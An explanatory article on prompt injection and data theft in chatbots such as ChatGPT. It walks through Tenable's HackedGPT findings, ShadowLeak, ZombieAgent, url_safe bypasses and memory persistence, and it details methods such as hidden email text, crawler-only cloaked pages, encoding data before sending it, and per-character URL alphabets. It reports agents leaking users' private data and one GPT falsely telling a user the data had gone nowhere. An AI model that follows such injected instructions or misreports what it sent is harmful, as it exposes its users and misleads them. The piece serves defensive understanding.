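# Security flaws in AI chatbots: data theft, persistent compromise and patches that do not hold

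## How a chatbot product is built and what counts as a security flaw

A consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude consists of a large language model and a lot of ordinary software around it. The model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It takes in text and produces more text. Most of what people expect of a chatbot comes from the surrounding software, which fetches web pages, runs code, stores facts about the user, opens their email and displays the answer. Hundreds of millions of people were using language models every day by late 2025, according to *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report by Tenable, which sells security software.

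Attackers can exploit the same abilities. Since 2023 researchers have repeatedly shown that text on a web page or in an email can make a chatbot send its user's private data to a stranger. Some of these attacks also leave instructions that keep working in later conversations. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) listed cases involving ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app, among others. What happens between a user's question and the answer on the screen helps explain why the problem keeps coming back.

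### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether a hotel in a travel blog suits the dates of a trip they have been arranging by email. The model receives other text before that question. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, starts every conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions on what the model can do and how it should behave. According to Tenable, ChatGPT's software then adds the user's memories to the end of the system prompt. Memories are facts and preferences from earlier conversations. The feature is on by default, and ChatGPT can save a memory without being asked.

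*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a feature separate from saved memories that keeps a recent history of chats and builds a profile of the user over time. OpenAI has since expanded the sources ChatGPT can draw on, which its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists as including past chats, stored files and, on some plans, content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can therefore have access to a lot of private data before the user types anything.

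The user's question comes next, with any attached files. The model cannot open the travel blog on its own, so it makes a tool call. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it writes a reply. Tenable found two commands for the web. One runs a search and returns a list of sites with short extracts, and the other opens a page if the extracts are not enough.

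Here Tenable came upon a precaution. ChatGPT hands the job of opening pages to a separate model, which identifies itself as SearchGPT and has no access to the user's memories or conversation. In one test the user's account held a memory asking for emojis in responses, and SearchGPT's response had none. The idea is sensible: a hostile page can sway only a model that knows nothing about the user. But SearchGPT's findings then go back to the main model, which does know, and Tenable managed to pass instructions across in that way. (Tenable worked this design out from the outside, mostly on the older GPT-4o model, and OpenAI changes its product constantly, so the details may have moved on.)

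ChatGPT needs the user's email to find the dates of the trip. It reaches the email through a connector, a link that lets the chatbot read or act in another account. Connecting an inbox is risky because it holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can add text to it.

If the user also wants a budget worked out from a spreadsheet, the model writes a short program and the software runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code away from private data and the open internet. ChatGPT's sandbox does contain the user's uploaded files, so their privacy depends mostly on blocking the code's access to the internet. According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), OpenAI says the sandbox cannot make direct outbound network requests.

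Then the model writes its reply, and a web page or phone app displays it. This last step is one of the most useful to an attacker. The reply is text with formatting codes, which the display turns into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the software requests it from a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can contain data as well as a destination, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If attackers get the model to write an image address on their own site that includes the user's travel dates, the dates arrive in their log without the user clicking anything. OpenAI runs a check called url_safe on most addresses before ChatGPT displays them.

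The table marks the places where data and outsiders' text come in and where data can go out.

| Part of the product | Private data coming in | Outsiders' text coming in | Possible ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and memories | Saved facts, profile built from past chats | Only what an earlier attack has planted | None directly |
| User's message and uploads | Whatever the user types or attaches | Copied prompts, documents by other people | None directly |
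| Search and browsing | Details from memory that shape a search query | Web pages, reader comments, search extracts | Search queries, page addresses |
| Code execution | Uploaded files | Text inside those files | Any network route the sandbox leaves open |
| Connectors | Email, documents, code | Messages from strangers, shared files | Sent messages, shared or edited records |
| Display of the reply | Anything in the context | Anything in the context | Images that load unprompted, links the user clicks |

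OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that limits outbound requests, intended for people with sensitive data. The setting restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web and switches off several features entirely, including the "agent mode" in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. These restrictions are in effect OpenAI's own list of ways data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that even with the setting on, risk can remain through connected apps and through combinations of features that nobody foresaw.

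### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the memories, the question, the blog post and the email as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. ChatGPT uses two sequences, with a summary passed between them. Markers show where the user's words begin and where a web page begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make a model tend to give more weight to some passages than to others, but nothing in the software enforces this. According to Willison, the weakness is that models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from.

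Willison named the resulting attack prompt injection. In this attack, text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The attack is indirect when the text arrives in content the chatbot reads, such as the travel blog or an email. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks depend on a program mixing trusted and untrusted text.

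The same attack on a language model can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that took over ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model does not follow the attacker's instructions. This lowers the risk for the average user, but an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people can still succeed with some of them.

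### Who is harmed, and which promise breaks

A security flaw is a weakness that lets one party reach another party's data, or act in another party's name, across a boundary that the vendor promised to enforce. People use the term loosely for almost anything bad that a chatbot does, but this narrower definition is more useful. Applying it means asking who is harmed and which promise was broken.

The notion of a security boundary comes from older software. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows define it as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. When someone reports a bug, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature. Microsoft publishes a table of Windows boundaries, including one that prevents a user from reading another user's data without authorization. OpenAI's security promises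 for ChatGPT are spread across help pages and blog posts. The broadest, which OpenAI calls a core security expectation, is that potentially dangerous actions and transmissions of potentially sensitive information should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards.

Vendors also take a report more seriously if the flaw can harm another person. On Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems, a prompt injection is "critical" if, with no interaction from the victim, it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Security researchers call these attacks zero-click and one-click. A zero-click attack on a chatbot needs no action from the victim beyond normal use. In Tenable's example, the user asks ChatGPT a question, and the search finds a page that the attacker has prepared.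 A one-click attack needs one further action, typically opening a link. Tenable found that a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt in its address, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the page opened.

The definition excludes several things that often get the same label. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its own content rules, for instance to produce instructions for a weapon. This can do real harm, but the user is the one breaking the rules, and no other user's data is at stake. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a third party in its definition of prompt injection. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection ignore the latter because they think a rude or reckless answer embarrasses only the model's maker.

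Vendors do not all classify these cases the same way. OpenAI (2026) opened a reward program for "safety" problems that accepts data theft by third-party prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time, even when the report does not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The program excludes jailbreaks. Google's program, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks as content-related issues. That seems right for an injection that makes a chatbot write nonsense, but not for one that sends out someone's tax return. The definition above is therefore based on an attack's consequence rather than its technique.

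A false answer is also not a security flaw if the model simply made a mistake. A company's own use of customer data is not one either. For example, OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the relevant setting is on. OpenAI discloses this and lets users turn it off, and no outsider gains access to the data, though people can reasonably object to the practice.

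### Two hard cases

Many websites and forums offer ready-made prompts that are supposed to improve ChatGPT's work. In March 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of another security company, showed that an attacker could write such a prompt to steal data. Once a user pasted it into a new chat, every later message could leak, along with text from uploaded files and the model's conclusions about them. The data left the sandbox through the internet's address-lookup system, which was still available there.

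This is a flaw in ChatGPT, not just a mistake by the user. The user entered the instructions, as in a jailbreak, but here the user is the victim and whoever wrote the prompt benefits. Someone who runs a strange program from a forum has little complaint against the maker of the computer, but OpenAI had promised that code in the sandbox could not contact the outside world, and no prompt should be able to change that. If ChatGPT had displayed the destination and the data, and the user had clicked "allow", the attacker would have committed a fraud without needing any flaw. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

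The other case involves custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers build by adding instructions, files and links to other services. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results and described some symptoms. The GPT gave an assessment, and a server the researchers controlled received both the assessment and the patient's identity. When asked, ChatGPT said the data had not gone anywhere.

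This case does not fit the definition of prompt injection well, because the attacker is the developer, and a model is supposed to follow its developer's instructions. Officially, the builder of a GPT cannot see users' conversations, and a GPT can send data to an outside service only through a feature that first shows the user what will be sent and where, and asks for approval. Check Point's doctor broke both promises, so by the test of the broken promise it exposed a security flaw, whether or not the technique counts as prompt injection.

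Both demonstrations were proofs of concept, in which researchers show that an attack works, usually by trying it on their own accounts. A proof of concept shows that a weakness exists but is not evidence that criminals have used it. Companies that sell security products also have a commercial reason to publicize such findings.

### Entry, access, exit and persistence

An attack that steals data needs three things: a way for the attacker's text to get in (entry), private data that the model or its tools can reach (access), and a route for that data to get out to the attacker (exit). Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. OpenAI's engineers use a related scheme with two parts, a "source" through which an attacker can influence the system and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Their scheme also covers harm other than theft, such as an unwanted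 purchase. For data theft, the three-part version is more useful because it separates what the model can see from where it can send data.

One of Tenable's demonstrations shows the parts working together. The attack began with a reader's comment under a blog post that the user asked ChatGPT to summarize. SearchGPT, which read the comment, had no private data to leak, so the researchers had it write further instructions into its summary. When the user sent another message, the main model, which had access to the user's information, read those instructions. The data then leaked through a series of images whose addresses spelled it out.

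The theft fails if any one of the three is missing, so checking for them is a quick way to judge a product. In July 2026, Willison pointed out in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that ordinary Claude chat has memories of past conversations and a tool for fetching web pages. The memories supply the access. The fetching tool can serve as both entry and exit because it reads strangers' text and sends out addresses. Anthropic's protection therefore consists of rules about which addresses the tool may visit.

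Persistence is an optional fourth part, in which the attacker's influence continues after the conversation where the attack arrived. Tenable achieved it by having ChatGPT save a memory that made every later response leak data. Persistence can also be the whole aim, with no exit for stolen data. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, each intended to make an assistant remember the company favorably. The companies wanted a place in the memory because its contents become part of the model's input again when the next conversation begins.

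## How outside text takes control of a chatbot

Prompt injection can be indirect, arriving in content that the chatbot reads, or direct, typed in by the person using the chatbot. In a direct injection, a shopper could type instructions into a store's chatbot that override the store's own, perhaps to make it print its system prompt. The US government's standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two by who attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. A third party carries out an indirect injection, often harming the chatbot's own user.

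A vendor can defend against direct attacks by watching for suspicious accounts and banning them, which is one of the responses NIST lists. This doesn't work against indirect attacks, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

A jailbreak is also typed by the user, but it targets the model maker's content rules, whereas a direct injection overrides the application developer's instructions. People still disagree about how to classify the two. Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treated jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition groups both under the broader heading "direct prompting attacks". The two can also overlap, since an injection can contain a jailbreak.

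In the earliest attacks, which were direct, the attackers wrote to the system themselves. On May 3, 2022, the company Preamble privately warned OpenAI that crafted input could override the instructions given to GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. It made the warning public that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). By then Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence, followed instructions in the sentence instead, even when the prompt warned of tricks. A day after Goodside's post, Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The same week, strangers got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president. In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published an early academic study,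 *Ignore Previous Prompt*. The indirect form dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could reach other people's chatbots through text the chatbots read. Bing Chat could read the page on screen from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and text on that page that the user could not see changed how the chatbot behaved.

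### Tenable's study of ChatGPT

In November 2025 Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which follows such attacks through ChatGPT from the first hostile sentence to the stolen data. The Hacker News credits the work to the researchers Moshe Bernstein and Liv Matan. They did most of it on GPT-4o and repeated several of the attacks on GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model. They reported seven findings:

1. Instructions in a comment under a blog post took effect when a user asked ChatGPT to summarize the page.
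2. A website built for the purpose could take over ChatGPT's answer to an ordinary question, because ChatGPT's search found the site by itself.
3. A link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the link opened.
4. Links that redirect through Microsoft's search engine Bing got past url_safe, OpenAI's check on web addresses.
5. SearchGPT, the separate model that opens web pages for ChatGPT, could pass an attacker's instructions on to the main model in its answer.
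6. A bug in the display hid those instructions from the user.
7. SearchGPT could also get ChatGPT to save a memory, which kept the data theft going in later conversations.

OpenAI has fixed some of these flaws. Tenable shows that each attack worked but doesn't report how often it failed, so the study is better evidence of what an attacker could do than of how reliably the attacks would work.

### Comments, search results and links

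People often ask ChatGPT to summarize articles, and many articles have a comment section where anyone can write. Tenable's researchers set up blogs with dummy content, left instructions in the comments and asked for a summary. SearchGPT read the comments along with the article and followed the instructions, so an attacker does not need to own a website or break into one. Tenable's March advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), lists news sites and blogs as likely places for such instructions because they accept text from visitors by default.

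Tenable calls the potential reach "tremendous" because an attacker could leave the same comment on many popular sites. That may be true, but the researchers tested only their own blogs, which had no active moderator or spam filter.

*ChatGPhish*, published six months later in May 2026 by the security company Permiso, showed that attackers could still use summaries to control what ChatGPT told users. Permiso's researchers added instructions to the description page of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in the Firefox browser and used its menu to have ChatGPT summarize it. ChatGPT produced a real summary of the project, then added a fake notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link the researchers had chosen. The attack also worked with an ordinary web page that they hosted. Firefox passes the page's content to ChatGPT, so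 this kind of summary may not involve SearchGPT's isolation. OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report, and its reporting program eventually closed a fuller one as a duplicate of an existing report.

An attack through a comment reaches only people who ask about that page. Tenable tested whether an attack could also reach someone who asked a question without mentioning a page. The researchers built websites on topics that almost no other sites covered, including one about a team called the LLM Ninjas. When they asked ChatGPT about the team, it searched the web, found the site and used it as a source.

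ChatGPT's search relies partly on Bing, which is unlikely to list a page that contains only instructions to a chatbot. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a way to inject instructions despite this. The software that fetches pages for ChatGPT's search identifies itself in its requests, so Tenable's server could send a hostile version of the page only to that software. Everyone else, including Bing and anyone who opened the site in a browser, got a harmless page. Once OpenAI's index had picked up the hostile version, an innocent question about the LLM Ninjas was enough to set off the attack.

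No other site was trying to rank for "LLM Ninjas". To reach people who ask about mortgages or flu symptoms, an attacker would have to outrank established sites, though a whole industry specializes in doing that. Tenable objects that search ranking was never meant to be a security boundary. It also cites tests that the Guardian newspaper published in December 2024, which found ChatGPT's search vulnerable to manipulation. The attack seems most realistic for narrow topics, such as a small company or an unusual product, where a new page can easily rank first.

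The third method requires the user to click a link, but the attacker doesn't need a hostile website. OpenAI lets people share links that open ChatGPT with a question already filled in. ChatGPT submitted the question automatically, so the attacker's text arrived as the user's own message. It went directly to the main model, with no web page or email for a filter to inspect.

According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the address could also select the model and turn on search. The prompt in the link could look harmless, such as a request to summarize a page where the attacker had put the real instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of staged attack, in which a short first injection makes the model fetch a longer one.

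Tenable reported the problem in April 2025. OpenAI had rolled out a fix to all users by April 30, but on May 6 Tenable found that the links still worked. On July 11 OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission, which use a browser signal to tell whether the request came from another site. *HackedGPT* appeared four months later, so OpenAI may have closed this route before most readers heard of it.

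### From the browsing model to the main one

An attacker who controls only SearchGPT can falsify a summary or, as Tenable demonstrated, add a link to a phishing site. To get past SearchGPT's isolation and reach private data, Tenable used a technique it calls conversation injection.

The attack, which Tenable summarizes as "ChatGPT is prompt-injecting itself," begins with a comment that makes SearchGPT end its summary with a second set of instructions, meant for ChatGPT. ChatGPT sometimes shows the user SearchGPT's answer unchanged, and the instructions then become part of the conversation, inside what looks like ChatGPT's own reply. When the user asks a follow-up question, ChatGPT processes the whole conversation, including that reply, and follows the attacker's instructions.

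OpenAI could hardly prevent this by throwing SearchGPT's answer away, because the summary was what the user had asked for.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model would obey instructions just because they appear in its own reply. Markers in a model's input label each passage with a role, such as the user, the model itself or the output of a tool. Models are supposed to take instructions from the user and treat tool output, including web pages, only as information. To test whether models really go by the labels, Ye and colleagues put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage had. Because the wording was identical under every label, the classifier could learn only what the labels do inside the model.

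They then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and labeled them as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, because the models relied more on how the text sounded than on its label.

The ratings also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send off a private file, attackers succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the hidden command registered least as user text and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. The classifier experiments used models that anyone can download, not the ones behind ChatGPT, and they did not reproduce Tenable's attack. Still, they make its success less surprising. A model that gives labels so little weight will sometimes follow commands in a web page even when the page is labeled correctly. In Tenable's attack the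 label was misleading, because SearchGPT's text appeared on ChatGPT's side of the conversation.

The attack's obvious weakness was that the user could read the instructions too. Tenable got around this by exploiting a bug in the ChatGPT website. Chatbots often put code in a separate box, which the model creates by starting a new line with a special marker, usually followed by the name of the programming language. The website did not display anything after the first word on that line. Instructions placed there stayed in the conversation, where ChatGPT could read them, but the user saw only a normal-looking reply. The hidden text appeared only if the user copied the reply and pasted it elsewhere.

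### Hidden text in email and files

An attacker can hide text in an email without exploiting a software bug. Most email uses HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which lets the sender choose the size and color of every word. A person won't see white letters on a white background or extremely small letters, but both remain in the text that a chatbot reads.

*ShadowLeak* (2025), by Radware, another security company, describes an attack on ChatGPT that used this method. An attacker could send an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT. The instructions took effect only later, when the user asked ChatGPT to summarize the day's messages or research a topic in the inbox and ChatGPT read that email with the others. ChatGPT then took names, addresses and other details from recent emails and sent them to a server the attacker chose. The user did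 not have to open the email or click on anything. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

Email attacks are easier to aim than attacks through the web. The attacker picks the victim and needs only an address, whereas someone who plants a comment has to wait for whoever visits the page. But email usually has to pass spam filters and other checks before reaching an inbox, and Permiso points out that web pages face no equivalent screening.

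Radware recommends, among other things, stripping hidden text from emails before a model reads them. This seems worth doing, and it would remove instructions written in white or tiny letters. But hiding the instructions only keeps people from noticing them. The model would also read them in plain black type, and people who have a chatbot summarize their inbox might still miss them, because they use it to avoid reading every message themselves.

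Attackers can also hide instructions in files. A user who uploads a contract or a job application usually did not write it, and documents have as many places to hide text as emails do. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers could plant instructions in the documents a chatbot searches, and they built an example with instructions inside an image. The Hacker News mentions a more recent attack, Shadow Escape, that began when a user uploaded a specially prepared document to a chatbot. Hidden instructions in the document could make the chatbot steal data from systems connected to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

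### The comparison with social engineering

Prompt injection attacks have changed, according to a March 2026 post by OpenAI. At first, an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to any AI agent that visited, and the agent would often follow it. Models have since become better at ignoring such orders, and the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the use of deception and pressure to get people to do something they shouldn't.

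OpenAI's example is the email, mentioned earlier, that worked half the time. It appears to come from a colleague following up on a meeting, and most of it is routine business about a restructuring. It then states that the reader's AI assistant has permission to look up an employee's details, and it presents sending those details to an outside address as a compliance check. OpenAI does not name the researchers who reported the email, but it is probably Radware's, since both accounts involve personnel records and a success rate of about half. Radware got considerably better results after it made the instructions sound urgent and the destination look like an official staff directory, changes that might well fool a human clerk too.

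Some companies sell what OpenAI calls "AI firewalls", which inspect incoming text and try to separate prompt injections from normal content. These filters can fairly easily spot a blunt order to ignore all previous instructions. OpenAI says they usually miss more developed attacks, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter inspecting the restructuring email has only the email itself, so it can't check, as the recipient might, whether the meeting took place and whether the company really uses such a compliance service.

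According to Radware, older defenses can catch attacks on databases by looking for a limited set of patterns, because those attacks have to follow the strict grammar of a programming language. An attacker can express the same request in English in endless ways, so Radware concludes that only a language model, or something equally able to understand meaning, can do the checking. But the checker also reads the hostile text and can be fooled by it. In 2022, Willison reproduced an early example in which the injected text included a message to the model checking for injections, and that model reported that there were none.

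Ye and colleagues see another drawback in relying on suspicion. A model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also treat its own user's upload requests that way.

Their experiments also suggest that the comparison with social engineering has limits, because a con artist needs a story that makes sense and these attacks may not. In jailbreak tests, which try to get models to answer forbidden questions, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning in the style of the model's own thoughts. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When they rewrote fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The same technique worked through a web page. Agents mostly ignored a hidden command on its own, but when fake reasoning was added, they sent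 off a private file in 56% to 70% of attempts. Some attacks probably succeed by being persuasive, as Radware's results suggest, and others because the model misidentifies the source of the text.

A filter has little to detect in either kind, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that its products must limit the damage when an attack gets through. OpenAI compares ChatGPT to a customer service agent who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and some of the lies will work. A sensible employer trains the agent to be careful but also has the computer system cap refunds, so that even a convincing lie can't get more than the cap. OpenAI applies the same approach when ChatGPT is about to send information out.

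## How data leaves through web addresses

An attacker can steal data by getting a chatbot to request an address on the attacker's site that contains the data, because the attacker's server logs the address. The first part of a web address identifies the site, and the site's owner decides how to use the rest. For example, a shop might put a product number there, and a search engine puts the user's query there. The attacker's server can return a blank page, since the data arrived with the request.

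### Images, pages and links

Images require the least from the user, because they load as soon as the app displays the reply. The user's own browser or phone sends the request. The user may not notice anything, because the picture can be a single pixel.

A chatbot can also open a page with its browsing tool. The request then comes from the vendor's servers, and the chatbot's reply doesn't have to mention the page.

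A link normally leaks data only when somebody clicks it. People do click links that ChatGPT gives them, and a link's visible text can be quite different from its address. Some apps can leak the data without a click. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch the links in a message to show a preview. If someone talks to an AI agent through such an app, the preview can send the data as soon as the agent's message arrives.

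### The first reports and url_safe

Roman Samoilenko found the image leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*. According to *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023), Samoilenko combined a single-pixel image with a web page that added instructions to any text a visitor copied, so that the visitor pasted them into ChatGPT without realizing. Rehberger looked at plugins, early add-ons that fetched outside data for ChatGPT, and showed that whoever controlled that data could steal the conversation.

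Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI on April 9, 2023, and OpenAI classified it as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. Microsoft had fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat by June 15. The fix used a standard web feature that tells the browser which sites a page may load images from, and the browser enforces that list whatever the model writes. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* lists four addresses, all belonging to Bing, from which the chatbot would still load images.

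OpenAI acted in December 2023. The day before, Rehberger had demonstrated the theft live on a volunteer, who was not amused. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the new protection, url_safe, as he found it that morning. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which replied that it was safe or unsafe. If it was unsafe, the browser never requested the image. (The iPhone app did not yet have the check.)

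In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) called it "a bit weird" to check images one at a time when OpenAI could have blocked all outside sites. OpenAI's approach let ChatGPT keep showing images from other sites, but it depended on the server's method for deciding which images to allow, which OpenAI did not publish.

Rehberger tried it with 36 images on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. He could not work out why the image for "a" loaded and the one for "d" did not, but nine characters were enough to send the word "hi" to his server, one letter per request. He considered this leak small, slow and fairly easy to notice. He suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images in a reply. He also warned that attacks usually get better over time, and this one later did.

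### Trusted sites that attackers could use

Tenable later concluded from its own experiments that url_safe checked the conversation, any subdomain or data added to the address, and whether ChatGPT trusted the domain (the site's registered name). Trusting a domain is weak protection if strangers can use it too.

Rehberger found an example in windows.net, which Microsoft uses for its cloud storage. Anyone can open a storage account there and read a log of the requests it receives. url_safe accepted addresses on that domain, so instead of sending single letters, ChatGPT could put the user's recent chat history into an address in Rehberger's account, and he could read it in the log. He had reported this and several other bypasses in October 2024, including one through apache.org, a second trusted domain where he could read the logs. The attack still worked when he published *Exfiltrating Your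 ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red in 2025, and OpenAI had not answered his questions about a fix.

Tenable found a different way around the check, through Bing. When Bing lists a website in its search results, the link goes to a bing.com address that records the click and forwards the browser to the site. The url_safe check always accepted bing.com, so an attacker who got a page into Bing's index had a trusted address that led to it.

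Nobody could alter these Bing links. Each led to one fixed page, so it could not contain a secret that the attacker did not already know. Tenable got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. To send "hello", ChatGPT displayed five images, using the Bing links for H, E, L, L and O in turn. Rehberger had used the same technique in 2023, but some letters did not get through then.

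Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on December 10, 2024, and the flaw was still open when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). OpenAI told Tenable in July 2025 that it had improved the check, and Rehberger dates a broader improvement to around August. Tenable still got its blog-comment attack, which used the Bing links, to work on both GPT-5 and the older model.

### ShadowLeak

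url_safe checked addresses that ChatGPT was about to display. In ShadowLeak, the hidden-email attack that Radware reported in June 2025, ChatGPT displayed nothing and opened the address itself.

The attack used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature launched that February. It spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. After reading the attacker's email, Deep Research took an employee's personal details from another message, added them to a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address. Radware saw no restriction like url_safe on which addresses this browsing tool could open.

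Radware had to revise its attack several times to get past Deep Research's other defenses. A direct request to send the data failed because the agent recognized it as malicious. With a better cover story, the agent went along, but it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. After more changes, the agent sometimes opened the address but left out the personal details. In the version that worked, the email told the agent to convert the details into a coded string first and presented this as a security measure. Radware believes this worked because the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. That is an inference from outside the system, but it is consistent with the attack succeeding every time in repeated tests. Radware does not say how many tests it ran.

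If Radware is right, checking an address for private data is a poor defense, because the model can rewrite the data in a form the check doesn't detect. OpenAI later adopted a rule based on where an address came from.

OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak by early August, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

### Why an employer sees nothing

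When stolen data leaves in an image address, the employee's computer sends the request. On an office network, that request passes through equipment the company controls, so a careful security team may be able to log it or block the site.

In ShadowLeak, the email went from Google's servers to OpenAI's, which then sent the request to the attacker, so neither crossed the company's network. The company could see that an employee was using ChatGPT, which it may well have encouraged. Its list of forbidden sites had no effect because its own equipment never handled the request. Radware concludes that the company has no forensic evidence to analyze at its network boundary.

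The same is true of any request that a chatbot makes from its vendor's servers. OpenAI is in the best position to notice data leaving, because its systems make the request. An employer has to rely on whatever records OpenAI chooses to provide, or limit what ChatGPT can read.

### ZombieAgent and ready-made addresses

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when explicitly told to add something. An attacker could still supply an address, but ChatGPT could not add the employee's name to it.

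On September 26, 2025, Radware's Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, reported a way around the ban. The attacker's email contained a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT found the private information and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses in order. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address. The attacker could then read the information from a log of the pages ChatGPT had opened.

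Requests can reach a server in the wrong order, which would scramble a name. Radware therefore gave each character a separate address for each position it might occupy, so an "e" in second place had a different address from an "e" in fifth place. The attacker can then reassemble the text regardless of the order in which the requests arrive. Text *b* characters long requires 26 × *b* addresses for the letters and 10 × *b* for the digits.

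Radware gave OpenAI an improved version three days later and reported a 100% success rate for it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's publication to January 8, 2026. (The same research showed how to make the theft continue in later conversations, by planting rules in ChatGPT's memory.)

Rehberger had spelled out "hi" this way in 2023 and Tenable had reported its alphabet of Bing links in 2024, so OpenAI had seen the idea at least twice. In the earlier cases the attacker needed it to get past a check on images, but here it defeated a different protection on a different tool.

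### How much a choice of address can carry

ZombieAgent works because a choice among web addresses conveys information even when the attacker wrote all of them. Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A choice among *N* fixed addresses conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, the number of such questions needed to identify one of *N* possibilities.

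With 37 addresses (one for each of 26 letters, ten digits and a space), each request carries about 5.2 bits. With 1,000 addresses, it carries about 10, so preparing 27 times as many addresses not quite doubles the speed. In ShadowLeak, where the agent could put any text in an address, 100 characters of encoded text in a single address could carry 600 bits. OpenAI's ban on altering addresses therefore cut the leak per request by a factor of more than 100, even though Radware's bypass worked every time.

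How much this helps depends on what the attacker is after. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits. To steal one using position markers, the attacker needs ten addresses for each of the 16 places, or 160 in total, and ChatGPT opens one per place. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the whole number comes to about 53 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store seven letters of text. That is enough to make purchases once the attacker also has the expiry date. A six-digit login code takes about 20 bits, and a single bit can reveal whether an employee's inbox contains a job offer from a competitor.

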